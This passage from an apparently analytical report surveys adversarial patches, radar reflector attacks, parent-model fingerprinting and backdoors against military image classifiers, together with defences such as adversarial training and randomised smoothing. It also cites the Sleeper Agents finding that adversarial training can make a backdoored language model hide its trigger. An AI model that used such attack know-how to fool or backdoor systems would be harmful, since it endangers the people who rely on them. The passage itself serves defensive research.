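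Distance limits how much of the pattern the camera records. Suppose the enemy fixes a sheet one metre square to the roof. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, the sheet fills 20 × 20 = 400 pixels. If the drone climbs until each pixel covers 20 centimetres, the sheet fills only 25, and detail smaller than a pixel blurs into an average colour. From the side, the camera may not see the roof. Printers cannot reproduce every colour in a digital image, and shadow, dust and mud change the printed colours further.

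Wang and colleagues required their attacker's changes to be invisible, but a physical attacker can use a visible pattern because people expect military vehicles to carry camouflage and markings. An analyst who looks at the picture as well as the label would still recognise a tank with an odd sheet on its roof. The danger is greater when software discards pictures labelled "civilian car" before anybody sees them.

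Drones also take many pictures, but combining them does not always help the defender. Suppose the system takes a majority vote over five frames and the errors in different frames are independent. If the pattern fools the classifier in 30 per cent of frames, the vote is wrong 16 per cent of the time. If it fools the classifier in 60 per cent, the vote is wrong 68 per cent of the time. Consecutive frames look alike, so real errors are not independent and voting changes the error rate less than these figures suggest.

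A second kind of sensor is a harder obstacle. Ordinary paint changes a tank's colour but does little to hide a hot engine from a thermal camera. If the army uses separate models for visible and thermal images, the attacker needs a disguise that fools both, and may need to know both parent models. How much this helps depends on what the system does when the two models' results differ. If it always uses the result from the visible image, the thermal camera adds no protection.

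### Making the fine-tuned model less like its parent

Wang and colleagues tried two defences on their face classifier. In the first, they deleted a random share of the pixels from each picture before classifying it, repeated this three times and took the majority answer. In the second, they retrained every layer while requiring the features of the training pictures to differ from the parent model's by at least a set amount.

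| Face classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Success, chosen class (%) | Success, any error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6 | 92.6 | 100 |
| About 40% of pixels deleted | 91.4 | 30.3 | 92.5 |
| Retrained to differ from the parent | 95.7 | 30.9 | 91.5 |

Both defences made it much harder for the attacker to obtain a particular answer, but neither did much to prevent errors in general. Stopping the attacker from choosing the answer matters more to an army worried about tanks passing as civilian cars, because an analyst will still look at a tank labelled "artillery".

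Deleting only 2 per cent of the pixels cut the iris classifier's accuracy on clean images to 52 per cent. An attacker who expects the defence can also delete random pixels while preparing the picture, so that the adversarial change still works after the defence deletes some.

Retraining worked better. On irises it raised clean accuracy from 88.3 to 91.0 per cent, while the success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen class fell to 12.6 per cent. Retraining the face model took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. Wang and colleagues saw no clear way for an attacker to get round this defence, because the attacker lacks the training pictures needed to repeat the process. They did not test an attacker who prepares inputs using several different extractors together, and the later results on transfer between extractors suggest that such an attacker might succeed more often.

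They also proposed combining models built from different parent models, but did not test it. They noted that attackers had already beaten such combinations in other settings by fooling all the models together.

Rezaei and Liu wrote in their attack paper that retraining more layers is not an effective defence, because a small dataset cannot change the parent model enough. Their survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) recommends making the feature extractor considerably different from the public one. An army therefore has to measure how much its features have changed and cannot assume that fine-tuning changed them enough. Training on adversarial inputs is another option, but it can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite a method that lowered it by 13 percentage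 points.

### Keeping the choice of parent secret

The army could instead refuse to say which public model it used, which would deprive the attacker of knowledge that the most successful attacks relied on. Hiding only the fine-tuned parameters would not stop the attacks on fine-tuned models in this section, since they all assumed that those parameters were hidden. *The Cost of Learning from the Best*, a conference talk about attacking closed object detectors with inputs made on open models, warns that hiding a model in the cloud may give a false sense of security.

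An attacker who can query the finished model may be able to identify its parent. For each candidate parent, Wang and colleagues prepared an image that made all of that parent's features zero. If the victim model uses that parent's feature extractor unchanged, its last layer receives only zeros and outputs its biases, which were nearly equal for all classes in the models they tested. The victim's output probabilities are then almost even across the classes. They measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfectly even and 1 means that a single class has all the probability.

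They tried this on seven fine-tuned models with seven candidate parents. The coefficient was always 0.058 or less for the right parent and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The method even distinguished two releases of the same Google network. However, it needs the scores for every class. It also did not identify the parents of the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, whose developers had trained more than the last layer.

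*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to identify a victim model's parent using only the victim's final labels. For each candidate parent, the attacker takes an ordinary picture and constructs a second one that looks different but produces almost the same features in that candidate. The attacker sends both to the victim and notes whether the labels match. If the victim has five classes, about 4 of 20 pairs would match by chance, so 18 matches would point strongly to that candidate. If no candidate scores above a set threshold, the attacker concludes that the parent is not on the list. Chen and colleagues report high accuracy from few queries and say that the method also works after fine-tuning. The army could use the same test to check whether a contractor's model comes from the parent named in the contract.

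Outsiders cannot query a classifier on a closed military network. An enemy who captures a drone might be able to query its classifier, even if the software is encrypted, by holding objects in front of the camera. The enemy would have to infer the label from how the drone reacts.

Attackers may not need queries to identify the pretrained model behind a military system if that information is public. EdgeRunner is known to have used gpt-oss-20b for one of its military models, and companies that sell to armed forces have commercial reasons to name a well-regarded base model. Engineers also tend to choose from a short list of popular models.

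If the attacker has to guess the parent model, secrecy protects less the better inputs transfer between the candidates. Suppose there are ten equally likely parents, and an input made on the right one succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it succeeds 5 per cent of the time on the other nine, a single guess gives an overall success rate of 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5 per cent. If it succeeds on the others 56 per cent of the time, the lowest average among Lei and colleagues' closely related extractors, the overall rate is 59 per cent, only about a third lower than if the attacker knew the parent.

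Hiding the parent is therefore worthwhile where it has no drawbacks, but the evidence does not justify relying on it. It protects most when outsiders cannot query the model and the plausible parents differ widely from one another. Retraining the model to differ from its parent can strengthen this protection. After such retraining, Wang and colleagues' own test could no longer identify the parents of the face and iris classifiers. That result does not show whether the retrained models would have escaped Chen and colleagues' label-only method, which was published three years later.

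## What has been tested on military systems and military data

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone has used these attacks against a fielded military system. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, describes a testing programme in *SABER*. It says that nobody has demonstrated attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial patches in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* repeated the warning about unknown risks.

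A secret attack could still have happened. An army that found a backdoor in its vehicle classifier would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would confirm to the enemy that the attack had worked. The enemy would keep quiet too, so that the army didn't replace the model. The army might also never find the backdoor. Its classifier already mislabels 8 in every 100 clean pictures, so an analyst who sees a tank labelled "civilian car" has no particular reason to suspect sabotage. The public evidence therefore consists of experiments, mostly on data that governments have released or on civilian substitutes.

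### RAND's feasibility study

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines whether an enemy could carry out adversarial attacks in a war. The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published it in 2022. In its scenario, American forces search for a valuable enemy object with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Software sorts the data because people can look at only a small part of it, and the enemy wants the software to miss the object.

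The team assumed that the enemy must change something in the physical world, since an enemy already inside the American network could do more damage than altering a few pixels would. An enemy limited to physical changes has to learn enough about the model to prepare an attack, then find a physical form for it that works from distances and angles the enemy cannot control. The attack also has to be better value than ordinary camouflage.

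The team used digital attacks on a small classifier to measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a civilian dataset of tiny images, and labelled 73 per cent of clean images correctly.

| What the attacker knew about the classifier | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including its parameters | 8 |
| Its structure and training data | 10 |
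| Its structure only | 15 |
| Its training data only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

The team recommends keeping parameters and training data secret, and says attacks are difficult partly because they require a lot of knowledge. Its figures only weakly support this, because a classifier with 18 per cent accuracy is as useless to an army as one with 8 per cent. The team suggests that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker could easily train a similar model. None of the five attackers had the public parent of the victim's model, so the test does not show how much that would have helped.

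### A Jeep, a drone and printed patches

For the physical test, the RAND team drove a Jeep around a remote site with desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They trained three vehicle detectors on different sets of overhead pictures. They used complete knowledge of the detectors to design patches, which they printed and put on the Jeep and on the ground along its route.

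Digital versions of the patches had cut the detectors' scores to nearly zero. The printed ones disrupted detection at low altitude, in some frames causing the detectors to report the Jeep as two objects, but had no effect above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Printing and distance may not fully explain why the printed patches were less effective. The team had tested the digital patches on pictures from the detectors' training collections, whereas the Jeep was a new vehicle in mostly unfamiliar scenery, and one detector often labelled it a building even without a patch.

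From this, the team concluded that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields to fool distant surveillance aircraft, which is possible only for objects that rarely move. The conclusion applies less well to the small drones in Ukraine whose software steers them through the final approach, because their cameras get close enough to see a patch clearly. The study gives no success rate for the low altitudes at which its patches worked.

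The team also calculated that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99 per cent of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle often enough to track it. At 30 frames a second, it would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This again assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If they are not, the gaps between detections could be much longer.

### Radar, radio and the study's conclusion

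Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses from successive points along the path of an aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into one detailed image. It works at night and in bad weather, but people find the images difficult to interpret, so software that can interpret them is useful. Much of the research uses MSTAR, a public US Air Force Research Laboratory collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Published classifiers identify more than 99 per cent of these images correctly, though the task is easy because each image is cropped around a single vehicle.

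The RAND team trained a detector to find MSTAR vehicles placed in larger radar scenes. Its average precision was 57 out of 100. When the researchers simulated a corner reflector, a metal object that shows up as a bright spot on radar, in the middle of each vehicle, the score fell to 32. Reflectors at random places in the scene made no difference. After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its score on such vehicles rose to 56, so the trick would probably stop working once the army noticed it and retrained its detector.

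In the third test, the team tried to prevent a public speaker-recognition model from identifying people in Mandarin recordings. The model named the right speaker 82 per cent of the time. An adversarial change to the recordings lowered this to 70 per cent, while two ordinary ways of degrading the sound lowered it to 56 and 32 per cent. The comparison puts the adversarial method at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to attack models that transcribe speech rather than identify speakers. The team also sent altered and unaltered recordings over a radio link, and both arrived with too much static for software to transcribe.

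Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Defense Department than academic research implies. Cheaper non-adversarial methods often work better, and a disguise that hides an object from a camera is unlikely to hide it from radar as well. But they warn against relying on a simple majority vote between sensors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after two of its three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

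The conclusion is persuasive for patches seen from far away, but the study leaves out decoys that cause false alarms, digital tampering, poisoned training data and backdoors. It also relies on armies noticing an attack and retraining their models quickly, although the team accepts that an attack designed to make software miss something is hard to notice. Distance should also limit a backdoor trigger painted on a roof, because the camera has to see it. But the attacker can train the model to respond to a large, plain shape, which would probably remain recognisable from higher up than a detailed adversarial pattern.

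*Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes research at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which works largely for the US government. The researchers inserted a backdoor into a common type of object detector, rather than a weapon system, and developed a method for measuring which factors make patch attacks succeed.

### Radar attacks since the RAND study

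Earlier radar studies assumed that the attacker knew the direction the radar would be pointing from. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *SAIPAS*. They simulated four reflectors on and around each type of MSTAR vehicle and used a search program to look for an arrangement that would fool a classifier from many directions.

The attack caused AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, to misclassify 69.1 per cent of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. Random arrangements of four reflectors caused errors on only 7.4 per cent, so the presence of bright spots was not the main reason the attack worked. The error rate was 40.7 per cent with three well-placed reflectors and 82.2 per cent with eight.

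A Chinese review of attacks on radar recognition, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, reports that adding a reflector fooled the classifier in 12.2 per cent of cases, and that adjusting the reflector's properties raised the rate to as much as 85.6 per cent. In the most successful version, the classifier's average score for "T-72", a tank, fell from 0.975 to 0.165, while its score for "BMP-2", an infantry fighting vehicle, rose from 0.024 to 0.833. For the army in the example, mistaking one armoured vehicle for another would matter less than mistaking a tank for a civilian car, but MSTAR has no civilian car class, so it can't be used to test for the more serious mistake.

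To achieve the 69.1 per cent, the attacker has to test arrangements on the victim's own model. Lemeire and colleagues also made arrangements on one network and tested them on four others. Those made on AConvNet fooled AlexNet, an older general-purpose network, in 76.9 per cent of cases, but arrangements made on other networks often transferred less well. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, so the attacker in effect had the same kind of training data as the victim.

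A real enemy may have no radar images from the victim's sensors. In *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave their attacker only computer-generated images and attacked models trained on real measurements. Their method made various existing attacks transfer better under this condition. *MAS-PD*, another transfer attack on MSTAR, had an average success rate of 68.82 per cent against vision transformers, a newer type of network, while the four older methods tested averaged no more than 50 per cent. Both attacks alter the digital image.

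None of these radar attacks needs the attacker and victim to share a pretrained model. They are evidence of ordinary transferability between models that perform the same task. An attacker who also had the pretrained model the victim's model was built from might do better.

These attacks are also untested outdoors. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on a radar system and that all evaluations in their field remain simulated. They also had to partly assume the strength of their reflectors, because MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale. They set a reflector's peak at half the average brightness of the vehicles' brightest points.

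RAND's result suggests that retraining could be a defence, but the test put the reflector in the same place on every vehicle. An enemy who can rearrange several reflectors after each update would be harder to train against. RAND also points out that bright spots attract attention and that simple software can find them without AI. Lemeire and colleagues see less need for subtlety, because people find radar images hard to read. Which view is right will depend on how often an analyst checks the images.

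### Backdoors in radar and overhead images

Research on backdoors in radar classifiers is more recent. *CMo-IABA* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its backdoor attack as the first attempted on SAR image classification. A search program looks for a faint pattern of noisy pixels that reliably triggers the backdoor and changes the image as little as possible, while keeping the model's accuracy on clean images close to that of an untampered model. The attack beat five earlier ones on both success rate and invisibility in tests on MSTAR and a collection of ship images, with six types of classifier. The pattern consists of changed pixels, so an enemy would have to add it to the finished image or find an object that produces the same pattern on radar.

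*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors in federated learning. In federated learning, each site trains a shared model further on its own images and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. This could suit allies who don't want to share classified images.

In their threat model, the attacker controls some of the sites and trains there on images with a trigger and false labels. The server weights each site by its number of images, so one compromised site among ten of equal size contributes a tenth of the average in every round of training. The server cannot inspect the images behind the update. Radar images also contain speckle, a grainy noise that varies from image to image and can hide a trigger. Hou and colleagues tested their defence against such backdoors on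 MSTAR and on ship images, again digitally. As in an attack through a pretrained model, honest sites continue training from parameters that the attacker has influenced, but here the attacker can renew the backdoor in each round.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) warns that people who analyse overhead imagery risk backdoors when they adopt open-source models with pretrained weights. The closest test to military reconnaissance is still the one of the Poison-then-Hide backdoor on overhead imagery, but it used civilian scenes and a digital trigger.

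*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, compared data poisoning with adversarial inputs as ways of deceiving an enemy's AI, but tested both on simulated clusters of points.

### SABER's exercises on vehicles and drones

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to replace such substitutes with tests on real equipment. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that laboratory results may not hold elsewhere because laboratory researchers usually control all the data and can see inside the model. The 24-month programme is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The team's targets are ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years.

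The programme's manager, an Army officer, presented the plan to possible contractors in March 2025. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes two nine-month exercises, with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, a driverless ground vehicle must cross difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. In the second, a small helicopter-type drone must complete a reconnaissance or strike mission despite interference. The red team may combine physical changes, adversarial inputs, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack works by affecting the AI.

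Bastian proposes to score the red team with

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, P is 0.5. With T at 0.4, C at 0.3 and equal weights, the weighted sum is 0.4 and R is 2.5. The target for the final experiment in each exercise is a score 40 per cent above the first, or 3.5 if the first score was 2.5.

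A weaker attack can get the same score if it needs fewer resources. If the vehicle slows only to 16 kilometres an hour, P is 0.8, and with T and C both at 0.2 the sum is again 0.4. An outsider therefore could not tell from a published value of R how badly the vehicle performed. Attack success rates or the speeds themselves would be more informative.

BAE Systems received a 3.9 million dollar contract in 2026 to develop ways of assessing the vulnerabilities of ground and air systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. In May of that year, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year contract worth 4 million dollars. It leads the development of physical attacks and will take part in field tests. Both announcements describe planned work and contain no test results.

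Some of the results may never become public. Bastian's diagram of the programme separates the participants with a "classified tear line", the boundary beyond which information is secret. The secrecy is understandable, since a detailed account of how to stop a vehicle about to enter service would help an enemy, but it means that a lack of published failures will not show that the systems passed.

We may learn less from SABER about transfer learning than about attacks in the field. Bastian lists poisoned training data and direct tampering with the model among the methods of attack, along with adversarial patches and backdoor triggers. But the red team will attack existing systems that separate "blue teams" provide, and both exercises concentrate on disrupting what the vehicle or drone perceives. The red team could test the effect of a tampered parent model only if the organisers let it alter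 a model before the owner fine-tunes it.

### Which routes have military evidence

The evidence is strongest for adversarial inputs and weakest for the attacks that depend most on transfer learning.

| Attack route | Closest evidence to military use | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input, attacker knows the finished model | Patches on a Jeep (RAND); reflectors on MSTAR vehicles (Lemeire and colleagues) | Physical for the Jeep, simulated for radar |
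| Adversarial input made on another model | Transfer between MSTAR classifiers | Digital or simulated |
| Adversarial input made on the public parent | Civilian faces, traffic signs and similar data | Digital |
| Backdoor planted during training | MSTAR classifiers, including shared training between sites | Digital |
| Backdoor in a downloaded parent that the victim fine-tunes | Civilian overhead scenes | Digital |
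| Pretrained model that records the user's data | Civilian pictures and text | Digital |

The 2026 paper on moving adversarial patches from the computer to the physical world is a partial exception. Its target was a vehicle detector built by transfer learning, but that alone doesn't show that an enemy with only the public parent model could have made the patch.

Researchers could fill part of the gap without secret data by planting a backdoor in a public ResNet-50, fine-tuning it on MSTAR as a military developer might, and measuring how much of the backdoor survives. The result is hard to predict from the civilian results. Radar images look so unlike everyday photographs that fine-tuning might have to change the early layers a great deal, which could erase more of the backdoor and make the public model less useful for preparing adversarial inputs. But a developer with only a small set of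 images might keep those layers frozen and leave the backdoor in place.

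## Adversarial training and certified robustness

RAND's radar detector regained almost all of its score after the team retrained it on vehicles with reflectors. In adversarial training, developers build this kind of retraining into every step of a model's development by attacking the model as they train it.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for those that give the lowest average loss on the worst version of each picture:

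min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the picture. The limit ε usually applies to each colour value separately, so if ε is 8, no value may change by more than 8 on the scale of 0 to 255.

Suppose the army's classifier gives a picture of a tank a probability of 0.9 for "tank", which is a loss of 0.11. The training software first attacks the picture with the same kind of search an enemy would use. In a common version, it moves every colour value 2 steps in whichever direction raises the loss, does this seven times, and limits each value's total change to 8. A value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128 and stay there. If the attack lowers the probability of "tank" to 0.01, the loss rises to 4.6. The software then adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower that loss, with the label still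 "tank". It has to search again the next time the picture comes up, because the parameters have changed and a different δ may now raise the loss most.

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because they add up across many values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a model computed its preference for "tank" over "car" by adding them up with weights of about 0.001 each. Moving every value by 8/255 in the worst direction would shift the total by 4.7, enough to erase a lead of 4, which softmax turns into a probability of 98 per cent. Adversarial training pushes the model to rely less on thousands of faint clues and more on features that small changes cannot move. This lowers accuracy on clean pictures, where the faint clues are often useful.

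### The cost in time and clean accuracy

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, timed adversarial fine-tuning on one image network. Fine-tuning every layer took 2.26 hours normally and 13.5 hours with the seven-step attack. Training only the last layer took 0.71 hours normally and almost 12 with the attack. Freezing the feature extractor saves little time because generating the attacks takes up most of it. Using a single large step per image cut the time to a quarter and, at ε = 8, lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 1.39 percentage points. Models trained from scratch with this shortcut tend to lose nearly all their resistance to stronger attacks, but the models in this study, which started from an adversarially pretrained parent, did not.

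The seven-step version took about 41 minutes on a small collection of flower pictures. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop an army with 2,000 pictures, but the loss of clean accuracy is a more serious problem. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) measured this loss in an image network with 85 million parameters, fine-tuned from an ordinary, non-robust parent model by training every layer with ε at 8.

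| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary model (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained (%) | Accuracy under attack, adversarially trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 96.3 | 85.0 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 86.1 | 64.1 | 22.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 80.9 | 58.8 | 14.9 |

The ordinary models scored zero under attack on all three. The attacker in these tests knew the finished model's parameters.

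On the CIFAR-10 figures, the adversarially trained model gives more correct answers overall only if the enemy attacks more than about 21 per cent of pictures, which few armies would expect. The trade can still be worthwhile, because the enemy chooses which pictures to attack, and missing one tank may do more harm than mislabelling several lorries. But with a similar loss of accuracy, the army's classifier would mislabel 19 in every 100 clean pictures instead of 8, even when no one was attacking it.

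### Does robustness pass from the parent to the fine-tuned model?

The army could try to avoid this work by downloading a parent that somebody else has already trained adversarially. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested this with two versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They froze each extractor and trained a new last layer on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The model with the ordinary parent classified 90.5 per cent of clean pictures correctly, but almost none under attack. The model with the robust parent classified 88.3 per cent correctly on clean pictures and 22.7 per cent under attack. That was less than half the 53.1 per cent under attack that a similar network reached when they trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10 itself.

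In a separate test, robust networks stayed robust when only their last few layers were retrained on clean pictures, but robustness dropped suddenly when more layers were retrained. The robustness evidently lies in the feature extractor. If no permitted change can move a picture's features by more than s, and the features lie further than s from the last layer's boundary with any other class, the label cannot change. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to speech in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*. They make a frozen model's features more stable before its later tasks are known, then increase the distance to the boundary for each new task without making adversarial inputs for that task.

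*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), by Salman and others, tested whether a robust parent is a better starting point even when there is no attack. Robust parents matched or beat ordinary ones on 12 classification tasks, and on detecting and outlining objects, despite their lower accuracy on the original task. This conflicts with the small loss of clean accuracy that Shafahi and colleagues saw. The results also don't establish how much robustness the fine-tuned models keep.

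Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses from pretrained ones. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) traced this vulnerability to fragile features learned in ordinary pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that when the feature extractor is frozen, the pretrained model's vulnerability largely predicts the new model's.

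Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, followed 231 models through ordinary fine-tuning from an ordinary pretrained model. On a dataset with 256 object categories, accuracy under attack rose to about 25 per cent after some 400 training steps, then fell to about 10 per cent, while clean accuracy reached about 90 per cent. Stopping early would preserve a little more robustness. But the attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, and if it could change them by 8/255, the models would probably have no robustness to preserve.

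An army that wants a robust model therefore has to use adversarial inputs in its own fine-tuning. The number of layers to train depends on the task. The table gives results from Zhao and Bagchi, who started from a robust parent and fine-tuned it with the seven-step attack at ε = 8. Each cell gives accuracy on clean pictures and then under attack.

| Layers trained | 256 kinds of object (%) | Dog breeds (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
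|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 85.8 / 53.4 | 88.0 / 34.2 | 85.5 / 35.2 |
| Small added adapter layers | 83.2 / 57.8 | 85.0 / 36.8 | 92.1 / 58.9 |
| Every layer | 76.3 / 50.2 | 65.3 / 24.5 | 91.5 / 60.1 |

Training every layer did worst on dogs, probably because the pretraining pictures already included many breeds and the parent's features needed little change. The frozen extractor was far behind on CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures look unlike the pretraining ones. Aerial pictures of vehicles are also unlike everyday photographs, so freezing the extractor may be a poor choice for the army. The adapters did well on all three. The scores are somewhat inflated because Zhao and Bagchi report each model at the point in training where it best resisted attacks on the test pictures.

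Adapters look worse when the parent is not robust. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA adapters reached 38.6 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, against 41.2 for training every layer, but only 4.9 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, against 14.9. Without a robust parent, an adapter has to create good features rather than just preserve them, and its small matrices may not have enough capacity to do so. Their own method trains only the 5 per cent of existing parameters that respond most strongly to adversarial inputs. It scored 41.6 and 14.3 per cent on the two datasets, and needed about a gigabyte less memory than full training but no less time.

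Adversarial fine-tuning can also fail outright when it starts from a pretrained model that isn't robust. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that strong attacks early in training stop the model from learning its new task, and varies the attack strength, ε, during training to prevent this.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), partly from a laboratory of the defence company Thales, is the broadest comparison. It covers 40 parents, two kinds of adversarial training and three ways of fine-tuning on six small datasets. Robust parents took the top three places when the developer trained only the last layer, or trained every layer for 5 passes over the data. When every layer was trained for 50 passes, the best robust parent came ninth, and an ordinary parent came first with an average accuracy of 66 per cent over clean and perturbed images. However, the robust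 parents had all learned from a smaller image collection than the winner, so the ranking does not isolate the value of robust pretraining.

One of the six datasets contains satellite pictures of land use, on which the best model's accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for every kind of disturbance tested, with ε at 4. That is encouraging for overhead imagery, but a tank may fill only a few dozen pixels, while a field or a harbour fills the whole picture. In 2025 no robust parent model existed in the smallest size the study covered, 5 to 10 million parameters, which suits a small drone's computer.

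### Changes outside the bound

The training objective covers the worst change within ε, so it covers any change within that limit that an enemy prepares using the public parent model. An enemy without the finished model's parameters should also succeed less often than the attackers in the tests above.

Paint and panels change pixels by more than ε, the per-pixel limit used in training. A sheet on a tank's roof may turn 400 pixels from green to white without changing the rest. Engineers cannot simply raise ε to cover such a change. On the dog-breed dataset, with only the last layer trained, the accuracy of Zhao and Bagchi's model under attack fell from 69 per cent at ε = 4 to 34 per cent at ε = 8. On the dataset of 256 object categories, training every layer at ε = 24 did not produce a usable model.

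Defenders can instead paste patches onto the training pictures, as RAND did with reflectors. The model then learns to ignore similar patches, which gives the enemy a reason to try a different shape or place. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* found that models which do well against one kind of disturbance tend to do well against others, but it tested only small adversarial changes and computer-made effects such as blur and snow. Adversarial training can also make a model worse at handling such effects. On CIFAR-10 pictures with severe artificial damage and no attacker, Wang and colleagues' ordinary model got 77 per cent right and their adversarially trained one got 70 per cent.

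### Training against an unknown trigger

A backdoor inherited from the parent model is harder to defend against, because the defender does not know which trigger to include in the training pictures. Ordinary adversarial training might still cover the trigger if it is faint enough. The Poison-then-Hide trigger changes each colour value by at most 8 steps, which is within the limit of ε = 8, so the search for the worst change could in principle find it or something similar. A large shape painted on a roof is far outside that limit, so the search would not find it.

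Researchers have tried to search for the trigger during training. A trigger has to work on many pictures, so they look for one change τ that does the most damage when added to all of them:

min over θ of max over τ of the average of L(θ, x + τ, y)

The army's software would look for a single shape that makes the classifier fail on most tanks, then train the model to recognise tanks even when the shape is present. This can work if the search covers the real trigger or a similar shape. The engineers have to guess the size and kind of pattern in advance, and no pattern of pixels corresponds to a trigger such as the length of a conversation. The search may also find a natural weakness of the model and miss the planted one.

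Another approach alters the features directly, since any trigger, whatever it looks like, must change them somewhere. In the two-feature extractor, the latent backdoor moved a tank from (1, 4) to (4.8, 1.2), a distance of 4.7. To defend against this change, the engineers would have to train the last layer to classify everything within 4.7 of a tank as a tank. The cars are only 5 away, so many real cars would also be classified as tanks. The engineers could instead alter the features in earlier layers and let the later layers adapt, but they would still have to guess how large a change to train against.

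The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* reported that adversarial training can teach a backdoored language model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hides the backdoor instead of removing it. Tools that inspect models for backdoors can also wrongly flag adversarially trained models.

The choice of which parameters to train also matters for backdoors. Wang and colleagues' method leaves 95 per cent of the parent model's parameters unchanged, and the INFUSE attack on robot models worked best when the attacker put the backdoor in parameters that fine-tuning changes little. An army using the method on a tampered parent might get a model that resists small changes to its input but still responds to the trigger. The ranking of methods may reverse when the fine-tuning data is poisoned. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports that LoRA withstood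 a range of backdoor poisoning attacks on text models better than full fine-tuning did, although it was the weaker choice against adversarial images.

### Randomised smoothing

A model that withstands the attacks in one test may still fail against others. When Zhao and Bagchi retested their dog classifiers with a stronger set of attacks, on 1,000 of the test pictures, the accuracy of the version with adapters was 29 per cent, down from 37 in the earlier test. According to Shafahi and colleagues, adversarial training was among the defences that withstood the attacks in a 2018 study, which broke many others, but nobody can rule out a better attack. Certified robustness addresses this with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a given picture.

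Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for almost any classifier, including one built on somebody else's parent, without examining its parameters. The engineers add random noise to a picture many times, classify each noisy copy and use the most frequent answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. If p_A is the probability of the most frequent label and p_B that of the runner-up, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

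R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

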